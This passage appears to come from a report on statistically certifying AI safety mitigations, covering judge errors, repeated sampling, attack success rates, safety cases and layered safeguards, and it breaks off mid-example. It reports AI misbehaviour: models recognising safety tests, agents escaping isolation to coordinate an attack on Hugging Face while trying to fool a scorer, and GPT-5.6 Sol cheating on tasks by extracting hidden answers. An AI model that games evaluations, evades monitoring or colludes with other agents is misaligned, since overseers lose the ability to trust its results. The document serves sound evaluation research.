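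Testers can try to measure the gap by running the same tasks in obviously artificial conditions and in realistic ones, then comparing the harm rates. Vishwarupe and colleagues build an audit around this comparison. The audit requires a judge that scores both conditions the same way, and it doesn't work for tasks that exist only as tests, such as some elaborate attack scenarios.

More realistic tests may also reduce the gap. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic now bases some scenarios on real internal records and surrounds them with realistic infrastructure. Anthropic acknowledges that its measures of awareness are imperfect and that models may recognise tests more often than it can detect. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Anthropic's interpretability tools found internal signs of test recognition in about 26%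 of problems on one coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Checking what a model writes would miss any recognition it doesn't put into words.

Using new prompts isn't enough if the model can still recognise the test from its format. Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. The set also consisted of many variants of only three scenarios, so it provided far fewer independent trials than variants. Even if the model had not recognised the test, three independent trials without a failure would establish only that the failure rate was below about 63%, at 95% confidence.

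### Many agents and one cause

Independence can also fail because agents share a model, a computer system or a misunderstanding. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an extreme case. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 communicated through a message board that one agent had created in a shared software store. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

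Of the 1,200 agents that had found the board and taken part in it, 700 (58%) joined the attack. This isn't the failure rate for all of OpenAI's agents, because it leaves out those that never took part in the board. If OpenAI had launched 30,000 agents, for example, the rate would be about 2.3%. A standard calculation would then put it between 2.2% and 2.5%, but this assumes that each agent decided independently.

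In fact, they shared several causes. Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They also shared a mistaken belief that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and the attack grew out of their joint efforts to fool it. One agent coordinated much of the work. Out of 30 randomly chosen agent runs, METR found nine that had received assignments from it, directly or through other agents.

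For a certificate, the incident is therefore closer to one failure involving 700 agents than to 700 failures. If OpenAI repeated the whole experiment, an early agent might not create a message board and nobody might attack, or more agents might find the board and thousands might join. The narrow interval around 2.3% would predict neither outcome. (METR's own counts are approximate. Its investigators relied heavily on AI tools to read the records, and some of the agents' communication was missing.)

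Testers could get a valid count of independent trials by isolating agents properly, or by treating each complete run of the experiment as one trial. Isolation would make the trials independent but remove the conditions that led to this attack. If agents will be able to communicate in use, a test of isolated agents can't bound the risk of a coordinated failure. Repeating the complete run would keep those conditions, but 59 clean runs with tens of thousands of agents each would be very expensive, and would only bound the chance of a coordinated failure at 5% per run.

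### Harms that can happen only once

An AI system could harm a whole society, for example by causing a country's payment network to collapse. Testers can repeat a simulation of the event, but not the event itself. The second part of the two-part test then loses its ordinary meaning, because it allows a certain share of many settings to fail, and here the only setting is the society itself.

To assign a frequency to a single event, someone has to treat it as one of a group of similar events, called a reference class. The same event can belong to several classes with different frequencies, as the nineteenth-century logician John Venn illustrated with invented figures. Suppose nine out of ten English people are harmed by living in Madeira, and nine out of ten people with tuberculosis benefit from it. Both figures can be correct, but they support opposite predictions for an English person with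 tuberculosis.

A company that wants to show its next model is unlikely to cause a society-wide harm has the same problem. Suppose it has never caused one. The exact method for clean runs gives very different bounds, depending on which past releases count as similar:

| Reference class | Past releases without a society-wide harm | 95% upper bound for the next release |
|---|---|---|
| All the company's software | 3,000 | 0.1% |
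| Its language models | 40 | 7.2% |
| Its models with advanced hacking skills | 5 | 45% |

A common recommendation is to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. Here the most relevant class has only five members, and a class narrow enough to match the new model exactly would have none. A developer could get almost any answer by choosing the class, so a regulator would need to set the class beforehand and explain the choice.

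Even if people agree on how often an outcome occurs, that may not settle what to do. In 1878 the philosopher Charles Peirce imagined someone choosing between two packs of cards. One has 25 red cards and one black, and the other has 25 black and one red. Drawing a red card brings eternal happiness, and a black one eternal misery. Everyone would choose the mostly red pack, but a frequency of 25 in 26 describes many draws, and this person gets only one. Peirce answered that a rational person has to care about everyone who will ever face such choices, because the frequency is realised across that whole community. After an irreversible disaster, there might be no community left in which later successes could balance the loss.

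An average effect has a similar weakness. Suppose a safeguard would completely prevent a disaster in 60% of imagined repetitions and do nothing in the rest, so its average effect is 60%. Across many separate settings, most people would be protected, but in a single society-wide event, either everyone is protected or nobody is. Earlier good outcomes also can't make up for a later irreversible loss. If a company releases 20 models in turn and each has an independent 5% chance of causing such a disaster, the chance of getting through all 20 without one is only 36%.

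Other philosophers and statisticians reply that probability never needed repetition. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed the view in the 1920s and 1930s that a probability is a person's degree of belief, which shows in the odds at which they would bet. Someone can reasonably think a disaster has a 1% chance of happening even if it can happen only once. A regulator could then read δ as the highest degree of belief in disaster that it will accept, and the average effect as an expectation based on what it knows. This view also explains Peirce's choice, because the chooser should simply be more confident of drawing a red card from the mostly red pack.

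The main objection is that the answer depends on the prior, the degree of belief before seeing the evidence. Suppose one regulator starts with a 10% belief that a system is unsafe and another starts with 90%. If the evidence halves the odds that the system is unsafe, their beliefs become about 5% and 82%. Both reason correctly from the same evidence, but only one of them would consider approving the system.

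Under Kaur's decision rule, a regulator who thinks approving an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs the odds that the system is unsafe to fall to 1 to 100. That is a fall by a factor of about 11 for the first regulator and 900 for the second. If an unsafe system has a 1% harm rate and a safe one has half that, as in Kaur's comparison, they need 478 and 1,351 clean prompts respectively. Both tests are feasible, so the regulators can settle their disagreement about common harms by testing. For a disaster that has never happened, they may have no evidence strong enough to make them agree.

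A regulator can ask for results under several priors and approve a system only if it passes under all the reasonable ones. This makes disagreement about priors visible, but people may also disagree about which ones are reasonable. Anyone who bases a prior on past events also has to choose a reference class.

Another repair is to divide the disaster into steps that testers can repeat. If a disaster requires three safeguards to fail, testers can measure how often each one fails. If each has a one in 100 chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is one in a million. If a single cause can defeat all three, that chance may be as high as one in 100. Bensalem and colleagues warn that safety layers built on the same language model can fail together, and that even different models share much of their training data. Testers would therefore have to measure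 how often the safeguards fail together, and joint failures may be too rare to show up in tests.

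## What goes wrong when the outcome measure is unstable?

When a test produces thousands of outputs, testers usually use an AI judge to classify each one as harmful or not. Running more trials doesn't remove the judge's systematic mistakes. A mitigation can also change how often the judge is wrong, so an apparent fall in harm may partly result from a fall in the judge's accuracy.

### How a weak mitigation can pass

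Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. Its sensitivity (Se) is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and its specificity (Sp) is the share of harmless outputs that it clears. Testers then observe this harm rate:

observed rate = Se × true rate + (1 − Sp) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a safety training method cuts the true harm rate from 10% to 8%, an effect of 20%. The method also teaches the model to open its harmful answers with a warning. The judge never flags a harmless answer, but because of these warnings it catches only 50% of the retrained model's harmful answers, compared with 90% of the original model's.

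1. For the original model, testers observe a harm rate of 0.9 × 10%, or 9%.
2. For the retrained model, they observe 0.5 × 8%, or 4%.
3. The apparent effect is 1 − 4/9, or 56%.

The method seems to meet a 50% minimum, but its true effect is below even a 30% floor. More trials would only make the wrong estimate look more certain. With 10,000 prompts per version, the 95% interval would run from 50% to 60%.

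If the judge missed the same share of harm in both versions and raised no false alarms, the measured relative reduction would still be correct. False alarms make the reduction look smaller, even when their rate is the same in both versions. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% for both versions, a mitigation that cuts harm from 10% to 4% would appear to cut it from 13.5% to 8.4%. The measured relative reduction would be 38% instead of 60%, so a good mitigation would fail.

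Judge errors also change what a run with no flagged outputs shows. If the judge catches only half of harmful outputs, 299 trials without a flag bound the true failure rate at 2% instead of 1%. And if it wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, a perfectly safe system has only a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without a flag.

### Evidence that judges err unevenly

A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make one look safer than the other. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two systems that both produce harmful answers half the time. The judge is right about 80% of each system's outputs, but it makes more false alarms on the first and misses more harm on the second. The observed harm rates are 60% and 46%, so the second system looks safer even though both are equally safe. The paper also cites a real case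 in which two judges often mistook a distinctive safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) measured how an automatic scorer's errors varied with the prompt. He asked six language models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, then sent follow-up messages that either neutrally asked the model to reconsider or put pressure on it. The scorer decided whether each reply made an unsupported claim. In a balanced sample of 288 replies, the scorer agreed with a separate AI rater 92% of the time. But it flagged between 3% and 33% of the replies that the rater considered acceptable, depending on the prompt.

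According to the scorer, a message expressing certainty raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points compared with the neutral message. When the rater labelled the same replies, the increase was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. The scorer's estimate was 7.0 points higher than the rater's, with an interval of 1.3 to 12.8. Two other comparisons had the same direction under both sets of labels. Crayton's rater was a language model, so these figures measure disagreement between two AI systems, not how far either was from the truth.

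### Correcting the rates

If testers know the judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can reverse the formula:

true rate = (observed rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical tests in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges and add a confidence interval that accounts for chance variation in both the test and the human-labelled sample used to check the judge.

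In the false pass above, the correction gives 0.09/0.9 = 10% for the original model and 0.04/0.5 = 8% for the mitigated one, which recovers the true effect of 20%. But this works only if testers check the judge separately on each version. If they checked it only on the original model and applied the 90% sensitivity to both, the effect would stay at 56%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one human-labelled sample across models requires the judge to make errors in the same way on all of them, but here its sensitivity differs between the two versions.

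The human checkers need to read a random sample of outputs, because reading only the flagged ones would reveal false alarms but not missed harm. To find 50 harmful answers from each version, they would have to read about 500 answers from the original model and 625 from the retrained one. With 10,000 prompts per version and no false alarms, the corrected interval for the effect would run from about −9% to 42%, which is wide but enough to reject the method.

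A good mitigation could pass with a similar check. If the true effect were 60% and the judge caught 90% of harm in both versions, checking 50 harmful answers from each would give an interval of about 52–66% for the effect. Harmful answers would be rarer with the mitigation, so people would have to read about 1,750 answers in total to find that many.

The floor requires much more checking, because a judge may err differently in each language or type of harm. Checking 200 outputs from both versions in each of 62 settings would mean reading almost 25,000 outputs. At a harm rate of 4%, each sample of 200 would contain only about eight harmful outputs.

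Small samples can make the correction useless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it when checking whether items recommended by language models existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. Crayton tried the correction with 48 checked replies per prompt type, and it reduced one difference from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. He got a more precise answer by having the rater label the same cases under both prompts and comparing those labels directly. The correction also becomes unstable as the judge gets closer to guessing, because its denominator approaches zero.

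When testers can't check enough outputs, they can calculate the effect under the least favourable errors they consider plausible. Say the observed rates are 9% without the mitigation and 2% with it, and the judge catches between 70% and 100% of harm in each version. Ignoring false alarms and sampling error, the true rates are at least 9% without the mitigation and at most 2.9% with it, so the effect is at least 68%. For the observed rates of 9% and 4%, the same calculation gives a minimum effect of only 37%, which would expose the false pass.

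Human labels are also imperfect because people disagree about borderline answers, and a checker who can see the judge's verdict may be swayed by it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the verdict, which is easy to hide.

### When the judge is part of the proof

Some methods, such as Seldonian algorithms, build a statistical test into training or tuning. *Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, analyses a broad family of methods that enforce probabilistic limits on behaviour. It finds that learned evaluators can introduce dependencies that break the assumptions behind a certificate. A system may then appear certified while violating its safety limits.

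If the same judge labels every trial in a test, a blind spot affects all the labels at once. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the judge can't recognise the kind of harm a system produces. An unsafe system will then pass at least 10% of the time, however many trials the testers run. If the test otherwise has an α of 5%, the overall chance of a false pass is 14.5%.

Training a model to score well with a judge increases the risk, because the training can reward harmful answers that the judge mislabels. Setting aside fresh data for the final test doesn't solve this if the same judge labels it, because the judge still mislabels the same kinds of answers. *Towards Statistical Verification* derives conditions under which a certificate becomes valid again. A regulator could require a judge that the developer never had access to, along with human labels collected after training ended.

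### The same prompt on another day

A chatbot can refuse a request once and give a harmful answer to the same request the next time. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks its words, and the seed is a number that sets the random draw. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models at four temperatures, with five seeds each, and so got 20 answers per prompt from each model. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got answers with different labels.

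For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the most common of the 20 labels 92.5% of the time. When Larsen compared each answer with the most common label at the same temperature, the agreement was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

Testing one answer per prompt still gives a fair estimate of the average harm rate at the temperature tested, because lucky refusals on some prompts tend to balance unlucky answers on others. The 7.5 percentage points are therefore not the error in that rate. The risk is in treating one refusal as proof that a particular request is safe. For half of the 454 combinations of prompt and model that produced at least one fully compliant answer, an attacker could expect compliance within about two tries.

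Some of the instability came from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Larsen found that it sometimes gave mixed labels even when a model had answered a prompt exactly the same way five times at temperature zero. This happened for 9 of 154 such prompts with Qwen 2.5 and 1 of 643 with Llama. The judge was running at its default temperature, which probably contributed.

Differences in strictness between judges matter more, because they don't average out. Claude and a larger Llama model both labelled about 35,000 answers and agreed on 89%. Of the answers that Llama called refusals, Claude labelled 940 as full compliance, while the opposite happened only six times. The harm rate for the same answers therefore depends on the judge and on whether partial help counts:

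| What counts as harm | Llama judge | Claude judge |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance only | 5.6% | 8.3% |
| Full compliance or partial help | 13.0% | 19.6% |

If testers used Claude to judge the unprotected version and Llama to judge the protected one, a mitigation that did nothing would appear to cut full compliance by 33%. The judge could change by accident if a company retired or updated it between tests. Testers should keep every output so that one judge can rescore both versions.

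The test should use the same temperature as the product, because the effect of temperature on the failure rate is hard to predict. Broadwater (2026) sampled each prompt 100 times in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* and found that one model's failure rate rose from about 5.5% at temperature zero to 7.6% at temperature 1. In a longer companion study, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) found that GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate fell from about 8% to 3% as the temperature rose from zero to 0.8.

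Small changes in the wording of prompts can also shift results, by 5–20% according to a finding by Stanovsky and colleagues that Levy and Perl cite. A shift that affects both versions equally may barely change the measured effect. But if the unprotected version's harm rate stays at 10% while the protected version's rises from 4% to 9%, the effect falls from 60% to 10%. Testers can address this by writing several wordings of each request, sending all of them to both versions, and counting each set of wordings as one group of related prompts.

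### Attack success rates from different teams

Testers often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack worked. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that such rates often measure different things. If so, a regulator cannot reliably estimate a mitigation's effect by comparing one team's rate without it to another team's rate with it.

One reason attack success rates can differ is that the attacks get different numbers of attempts. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for one attack and 31% for another on the same model. A re-examination of their study pointed out that the first attack counted as a success if the most harmful of 392 answers to a request was harmful, while the second got only one answer per request. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer in 392 tries is 98%.

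A mitigation's effect can depend on the number of attempts, even when that number is the same with and without the mitigation. Suppose a filter halves the chance of success per attempt from 2% to 1% for every request.

| Attempts per request | Success rate without filter | Success rate with filter | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 50% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 39.5% | 38% |
| 392 | 99.96% | 98.1% | 2% |

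Each of the three effects is the correct answer to a different question. If attackers can retry freely, the bottom row is closer to what they would experience, so a regulator should set the number of attempts in the test according to how many the product allows.

Retrying can also make an elaborate attack look more effective than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. Chu and colleagues had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on this model, also with about 50 attempts. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but much of the reported success may have come from repeated attempts.

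The requests may not be harmful. The 160 included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten requests that were supposed to break OpenAI's policy on political activities and found that answering would clearly break it in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. A filter that blocked all ten would get credit for preventing harm, even though it was mostly refusing requests that could be answered without clearly breaking the policy.

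They recommend defining the attackers, requests and success criteria before testing, and reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system and type of attack. The simplest safeguard for a certificate is to have one team measure both versions under the same rules.

### When the scoring rule decides the result

METR (2026) ran into a scoring problem in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

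| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Excluding runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure, so it didn't have to choose a figure after seeing the results. But it didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The lowest figure also depends on how much cheating METR detected, since any cheating it missed would count as success.

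This was a test of ability, but safety tests also produce ambiguous results. Broadwater compared two models under three definitions of failure, using 90 prompts and 100 answers to each prompt at temperature zero.

| Definition of failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.25 |
| Harmful answers and other failures to refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.37 |
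| All of these and gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.49 |

GPT-OSS looks safer under every definition, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the gap. If the two models were versions with and without a mitigation, the mitigation's effect would be 76%, 91% or 60%, depending on the definition. It would meet a 50% minimum under all three definitions but fail a 70% minimum under one.

A mitigation that turns full answers into partial ones is harder to judge. For example, a model might give 100 full answers and 60 partial ones in 1,000 trials without a filter, and 20 full and 90 partial in 1,000 trials with it. The filter's effect is 80% if only full answers count as harm, 50% if each partial answer counts half, and 31% if partial answers count fully. A developer who could choose the counting rule after seeing these results would have a good chance of passing.

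Fixing the rule in advance prevents this. The rule should cover awkward cases, including partial answers, gibberish, cheating and trials that produce no answer. If experts can't agree on one definition, the regulator can fix several and certify the mitigation only if it passes under all of them. This keeps the chance of a false pass at or below α, just as requiring both a minimum and a floor does, but it makes good mitigations more likely to fail.

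Failing under any one definition on the list then blocks certification, so the regulator should include only definitions that describe real harm. Gibberish may annoy users, but it is rarely dangerous. A filter shouldn't lose a safety certificate because it makes the model incoherent on requests the model should refuse anyway. It would be better to count those answers in a separate test of usefulness.

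### When the measure improves but the harm doesn't

Even a perfect judge may be measuring the wrong thing. In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is a measure used in place of the outcome that matters to patients. For example, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict a higher risk of death, and doctors once prescribed drugs to suppress them. In the late 1980s, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested some of these drugs in patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had already suppressed. More patients died on the drugs than on placebo.

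A surrogate can therefore predict an outcome well in untreated patients and still mislead doctors about a treatment, because the treatment may also affect the outcome in other ways. Kaur applies this to AI and argues that a proxy supports claims about the real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population of interest.

Most jailbreak studies use refusal as a proxy for safety, according to Chouldechova and colleagues. Suppose a filter cuts detailed answers about a dangerous procedure by 80%, but most of the people it blocks split the request into innocent-looking questions or find the information elsewhere. The number who complete the procedure might fall by only 10%. Correcting for the judge's errors wouldn't reveal this gap, because the judge would have labelled every answer correctly.

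To validate a proxy, researchers would need to measure both the proxy and the real outcome for several mitigations, and check whether larger improvements in the proxy go with larger improvements in the outcome. For common harms such as scams, a platform could compare blocked messages with money lost. For rare and severe harms, researchers may only be able to measure an intermediate outcome, such as whether people complete a safe laboratory task in a randomised trial. Until researchers have validated the proxy, the certificate should state the effect on the proxy, such as "reduces detailed answers by at least 50%", and not claim the same reduction in harm.

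## What can support a certificate when repeated trials cannot?

When a harm is too rare or too severe to test repeatedly, a regulator can still ask for a structured safety argument, expert estimates, a Bayesian bound or monitoring after release. Each adds an assumption that ordinary sampling doesn't need, and the certificate's reliability depends on that assumption.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment, with evidence for each step. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries used such arguments long before AI developers did. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. An inability case is an argument that a model couldn't give dangerous help even without safeguards. If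 the model could, the developer needs the second kind, which is based on mitigations.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a case of the second kind. A hypothetical developer wants to show that its AI assistant adds less than a threshold, T, to the expected harm from one type of misuse. The developer is concerned about novices who have less than $30,000 and would spend more than two weeks on an attempt.

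1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent this route to harm.
2. Hired attackers try to get the requests answered. The developer records how many each attacker gets through in a given time, and grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model).
3. The developer adds the time that account bans would cost. Real bans would disrupt the test, so attackers only learn when they would have lost an account. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new one.
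4. The developer combines the results into a curve that shows how much time safeguards add for any number of requests.
5. Experts estimate how many novices try each year, how long they persist, and how likely they are to succeed in that time with no AI and with an unprotected one.
6. An "uplift model" combines these estimates with the curve to calculate how much harm the protected AI adds, which the developer compares with T.

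The uplift model treats safeguards as a cost in time. If a novice has to spend two hours evading safeguards for every hour of useful help, three months with the protected AI achieve only what one month would with the unprotected one. The added harm is:

attempts per year × damage per success × (average chance of success with the protected AI − average chance with no AI)

(The published formula uses the unprotected AI's success curve for the world with no AI, which appears to be a slip.)

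Here is a hypothetical example with 50 attempts a year, in which safeguards triple the time needed.

| Time a novice will spend | Share of attempts | Success with no AI | Success with unprotected AI | Success with protected AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 60% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Three months | 30% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| One year | 10% | 1% | 6% | 2.5% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.065 | 0.75 | 0.2 |

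The AI would add 0.685 successful attacks a year without safeguards and 0.135 with them, so the safeguards remove about 80% of the added risk. That would meet a 50% minimum effect, but if T were 0.1 attacks a year, the developer still couldn't release the model.

Attackers keep looking for weaknesses after release, so the developer in the example also keeps testing and promises to fix or restrict the model within a month if the estimated risk is on course to exceed T. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if someone published a jailbreak that worked on every request. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, because novices needed time to finish their attempts. A one-month response would be fast enough in that case, but not for a harm that someone could cause within days.

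The case doesn't require repeating the catastrophe, but it does assume that the list of routes to harm is complete and that every estimate errs on the side of caution. Much of the evidence is expert assessment, and Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. If 500 novices tried each year instead of 50, the added risk in the table would be ten times higher. T limits only the expected total, so a developer would need to show separately that safeguards aren't much weaker in one language or type of request.

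Some evidence also goes out of date. The example argues that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, partly on the grounds that language models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. Newer models are better at recognising tests, so a developer would need new evidence for that claim. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary by AISI, the UK institute that co-wrote the example, says developers have to keep revising a safety case.

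### Safety cases before training continues

In September 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

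The guidelines include checks on the people making the argument. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team must look for flaws in the argument and write a dissenting report, and the training team must respond. Senior reviewers then examine it, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority safety alert in time, the run pauses automatically. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model.

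The author of a safety case usually wants the system approved, and a dissenting report addresses that weakness. But the dissenter and the reviewers described there are OpenAI employees. A regulator could ask for an outside dissenter with access to the same evidence. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

### Estimating each step of a harm

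Clymer and colleagues' experts have to give numerical estimates for events that nobody has observed. Probabilistic risk assessment is a way to organise such estimates. It became prominent in aerospace during the Apollo programme, and nuclear engineers use it to estimate how often a sequence of failures would damage a reactor core.

Take a hypothetical assessment of the chance that an AI agent causes a country's payment network to collapse:

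1. Logs show that agents attempt a serious unauthorised action ten times a year.
2. Repeated tests show that monitoring misses one in 100 of these.
3. Experts estimate the chance, p, that a missed action reaches a system the whole network depends on.
4. Records of past outages suggest that operators fail to restore such a system in time in one case out of ten.

The expected frequency is 10 × 0.01 × p × 0.1, or 0.01p collapses a year. Each probability must be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. An agent skilled enough to evade monitoring may also be better than average at reaching critical systems, so an estimate of p based on ordinary agents could be too low.

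Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain why the nuclear method doesn't transfer directly. Engineers can divide a power system into parts with known failure rates, but nobody can yet divide a neural network that way, and an AI system may fail in ways its assessors never listed. In their adapted method, assessors therefore start from what a system can do, what it knows and what it has access to, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. They use reference examples to place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record their evidence and assumptions.

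Bands show uncertainty better than precise figures do, but the uncertainty multiplies across steps. If three steps each have a band that spans a factor of ten, the result spans a factor of 1,000.

Missing scenarios are a bigger problem, since an assessment effectively gives them a probability of zero. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate their probability and cost. US terrorism insurers already do something similar. In 2024, the government asked them to estimate their losses from a fictional car bomb in Atlanta that spread radioactive caesium over a specified area. Carpenter and colleagues' mathematical model supports keeping the two groups independent. Repeating the process identifies previously unimagined harms, though nobody can know how many remain.

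Experts will disagree about probabilities like p. Wisakanto and colleagues reconcile the evidence into one estimate for each risk and document the reasoning, so readers can see what the estimate depends on. Carpenter and colleagues have decision-makers summarise the underwriters' estimates. The result can depend on the rule for combining estimates. Suppose three experts put p at 10%, 1% and 0.1%, and the regulator tolerates one collapse in 5,000 years.

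| How the regulator combines the estimates | p | Expected frequency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 3.7% | Once in 2,700 years | Fails |
| Geometric mean | 1% | Once in 10,000 years | Passes |
| Highest estimate | 10% | Once in 1,000 years | Fails |

The regulator should therefore choose the rule before seeing the estimates. It could also weight the experts by their accuracy, using the risk analyst Roger Cooke's method. Experts first answer questions whose answers the organisers already know, and the estimates of those who do well count for more. For an AI catastrophe, the questions would have to come from related subjects, such as past cyberattacks, and experts who are accurate about those may not be accurate about an AI catastrophe.

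### Combining layers of protection

Developers often stack safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. Three filters that each miss 10% of harmful requests let through 0.1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they all miss the same requests.

Testers can narrow that range by sending each filter only the requests that got past the earlier filters. Suppose the first filter misses 10% of requests, the second misses 60% of those, and the third misses 80% of what remains. Then 4.8% get past all three. The third filter has an effect of 90% by itself but only 20% when added to the other two, so a regulator who requires a minimum effect of 50% would reject it if they tested it with the other two in place.

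The arithmetic is different when several conditions must all hold. Bensalem and colleagues give the example of a care-home robot that has to visit three rooms. One layer checks the robot's plan against its instructions and the home's rules. Another checks its surroundings and blocks a visit to a room where staff are carrying out a clinical procedure. The third controls its movements and stops it when a resident steps into the corridor. The robot is safe only if all three layers work.

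If each layer works 99% of the time, the chance that all three work is at least:

0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99 − 2 = 97%

This holds however the failures are related. In the worst case, the layers never fail at the same time, so their 1% failure rates add up to 3%. If they always fail together, the robot is safe 99% of the time. Shared failures therefore make the robot safer when every layer has to work, although they would make it less safe if the layers were backups for one another.

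Bensalem and colleagues also give a tighter bound, which adds, for each pair of layers, the chance that both fail. As printed, the formula can exceed the true figure. If all three layers always fail together, each of the three pairs adds 1%, and the formula gives 100% when the true figure is 99%. Adding the chances for only two of the three pairs gives a valid bound, which is 99% here.

With enough data, testers can instead multiply conditional probabilities: the chance that the first layer works, the chance that the second works when the first does, and the chance that the third works when both do. If each is 99%, the product is 97.0%. If the second is really 95%, the product is only 93.1%, so an error in one estimate makes the certified probability wrong by almost as much.

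Layers that use the same language model can fail together because a misleading instruction, an unfamiliar situation or a false belief that the model generated can affect every check it performs. Layers that use different language models would still check the same plan, so Bensalem and colleagues suggest basing the movement controls on a separate model of the robot's physics that shares no parameters with the language model.

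### A bound from the most cautious plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, show how to bound the chance that an action causes harm when nobody knows which theory of the world is true. They compare the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of them correct. If the committee acts on its average prediction, it may outvote the member who correctly foresees harm. If it always follows the most pessimistic member, one absurd theory can block everything. Their method listens to the most pessimistic member whose theory is still plausible:

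1. Give each theory a prior probability.
2. Update the probabilities as observations arrive. The updated values are called posteriors.
3. Rank the theories from most to least probable.
4. Keep a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction c of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it.
5. Use the highest chance of harm that any remaining theory predicts.

If c is less than α times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − α, the true chance of harm never exceeds this figure. Like a certificate's error rate, α is the most the chance of failure can be. The result holds because data that the true theory generates rarely count heavily against it. The chance that the theory's posterior ever falls below α times its prior is at most α, so a low enough c will probably keep the theory on the list.

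Suppose there are four theories, each with a prior of 25%, and the observations so far give these posteriors:

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 20% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 8% | 3% |
| 4 | 2% | 40% |

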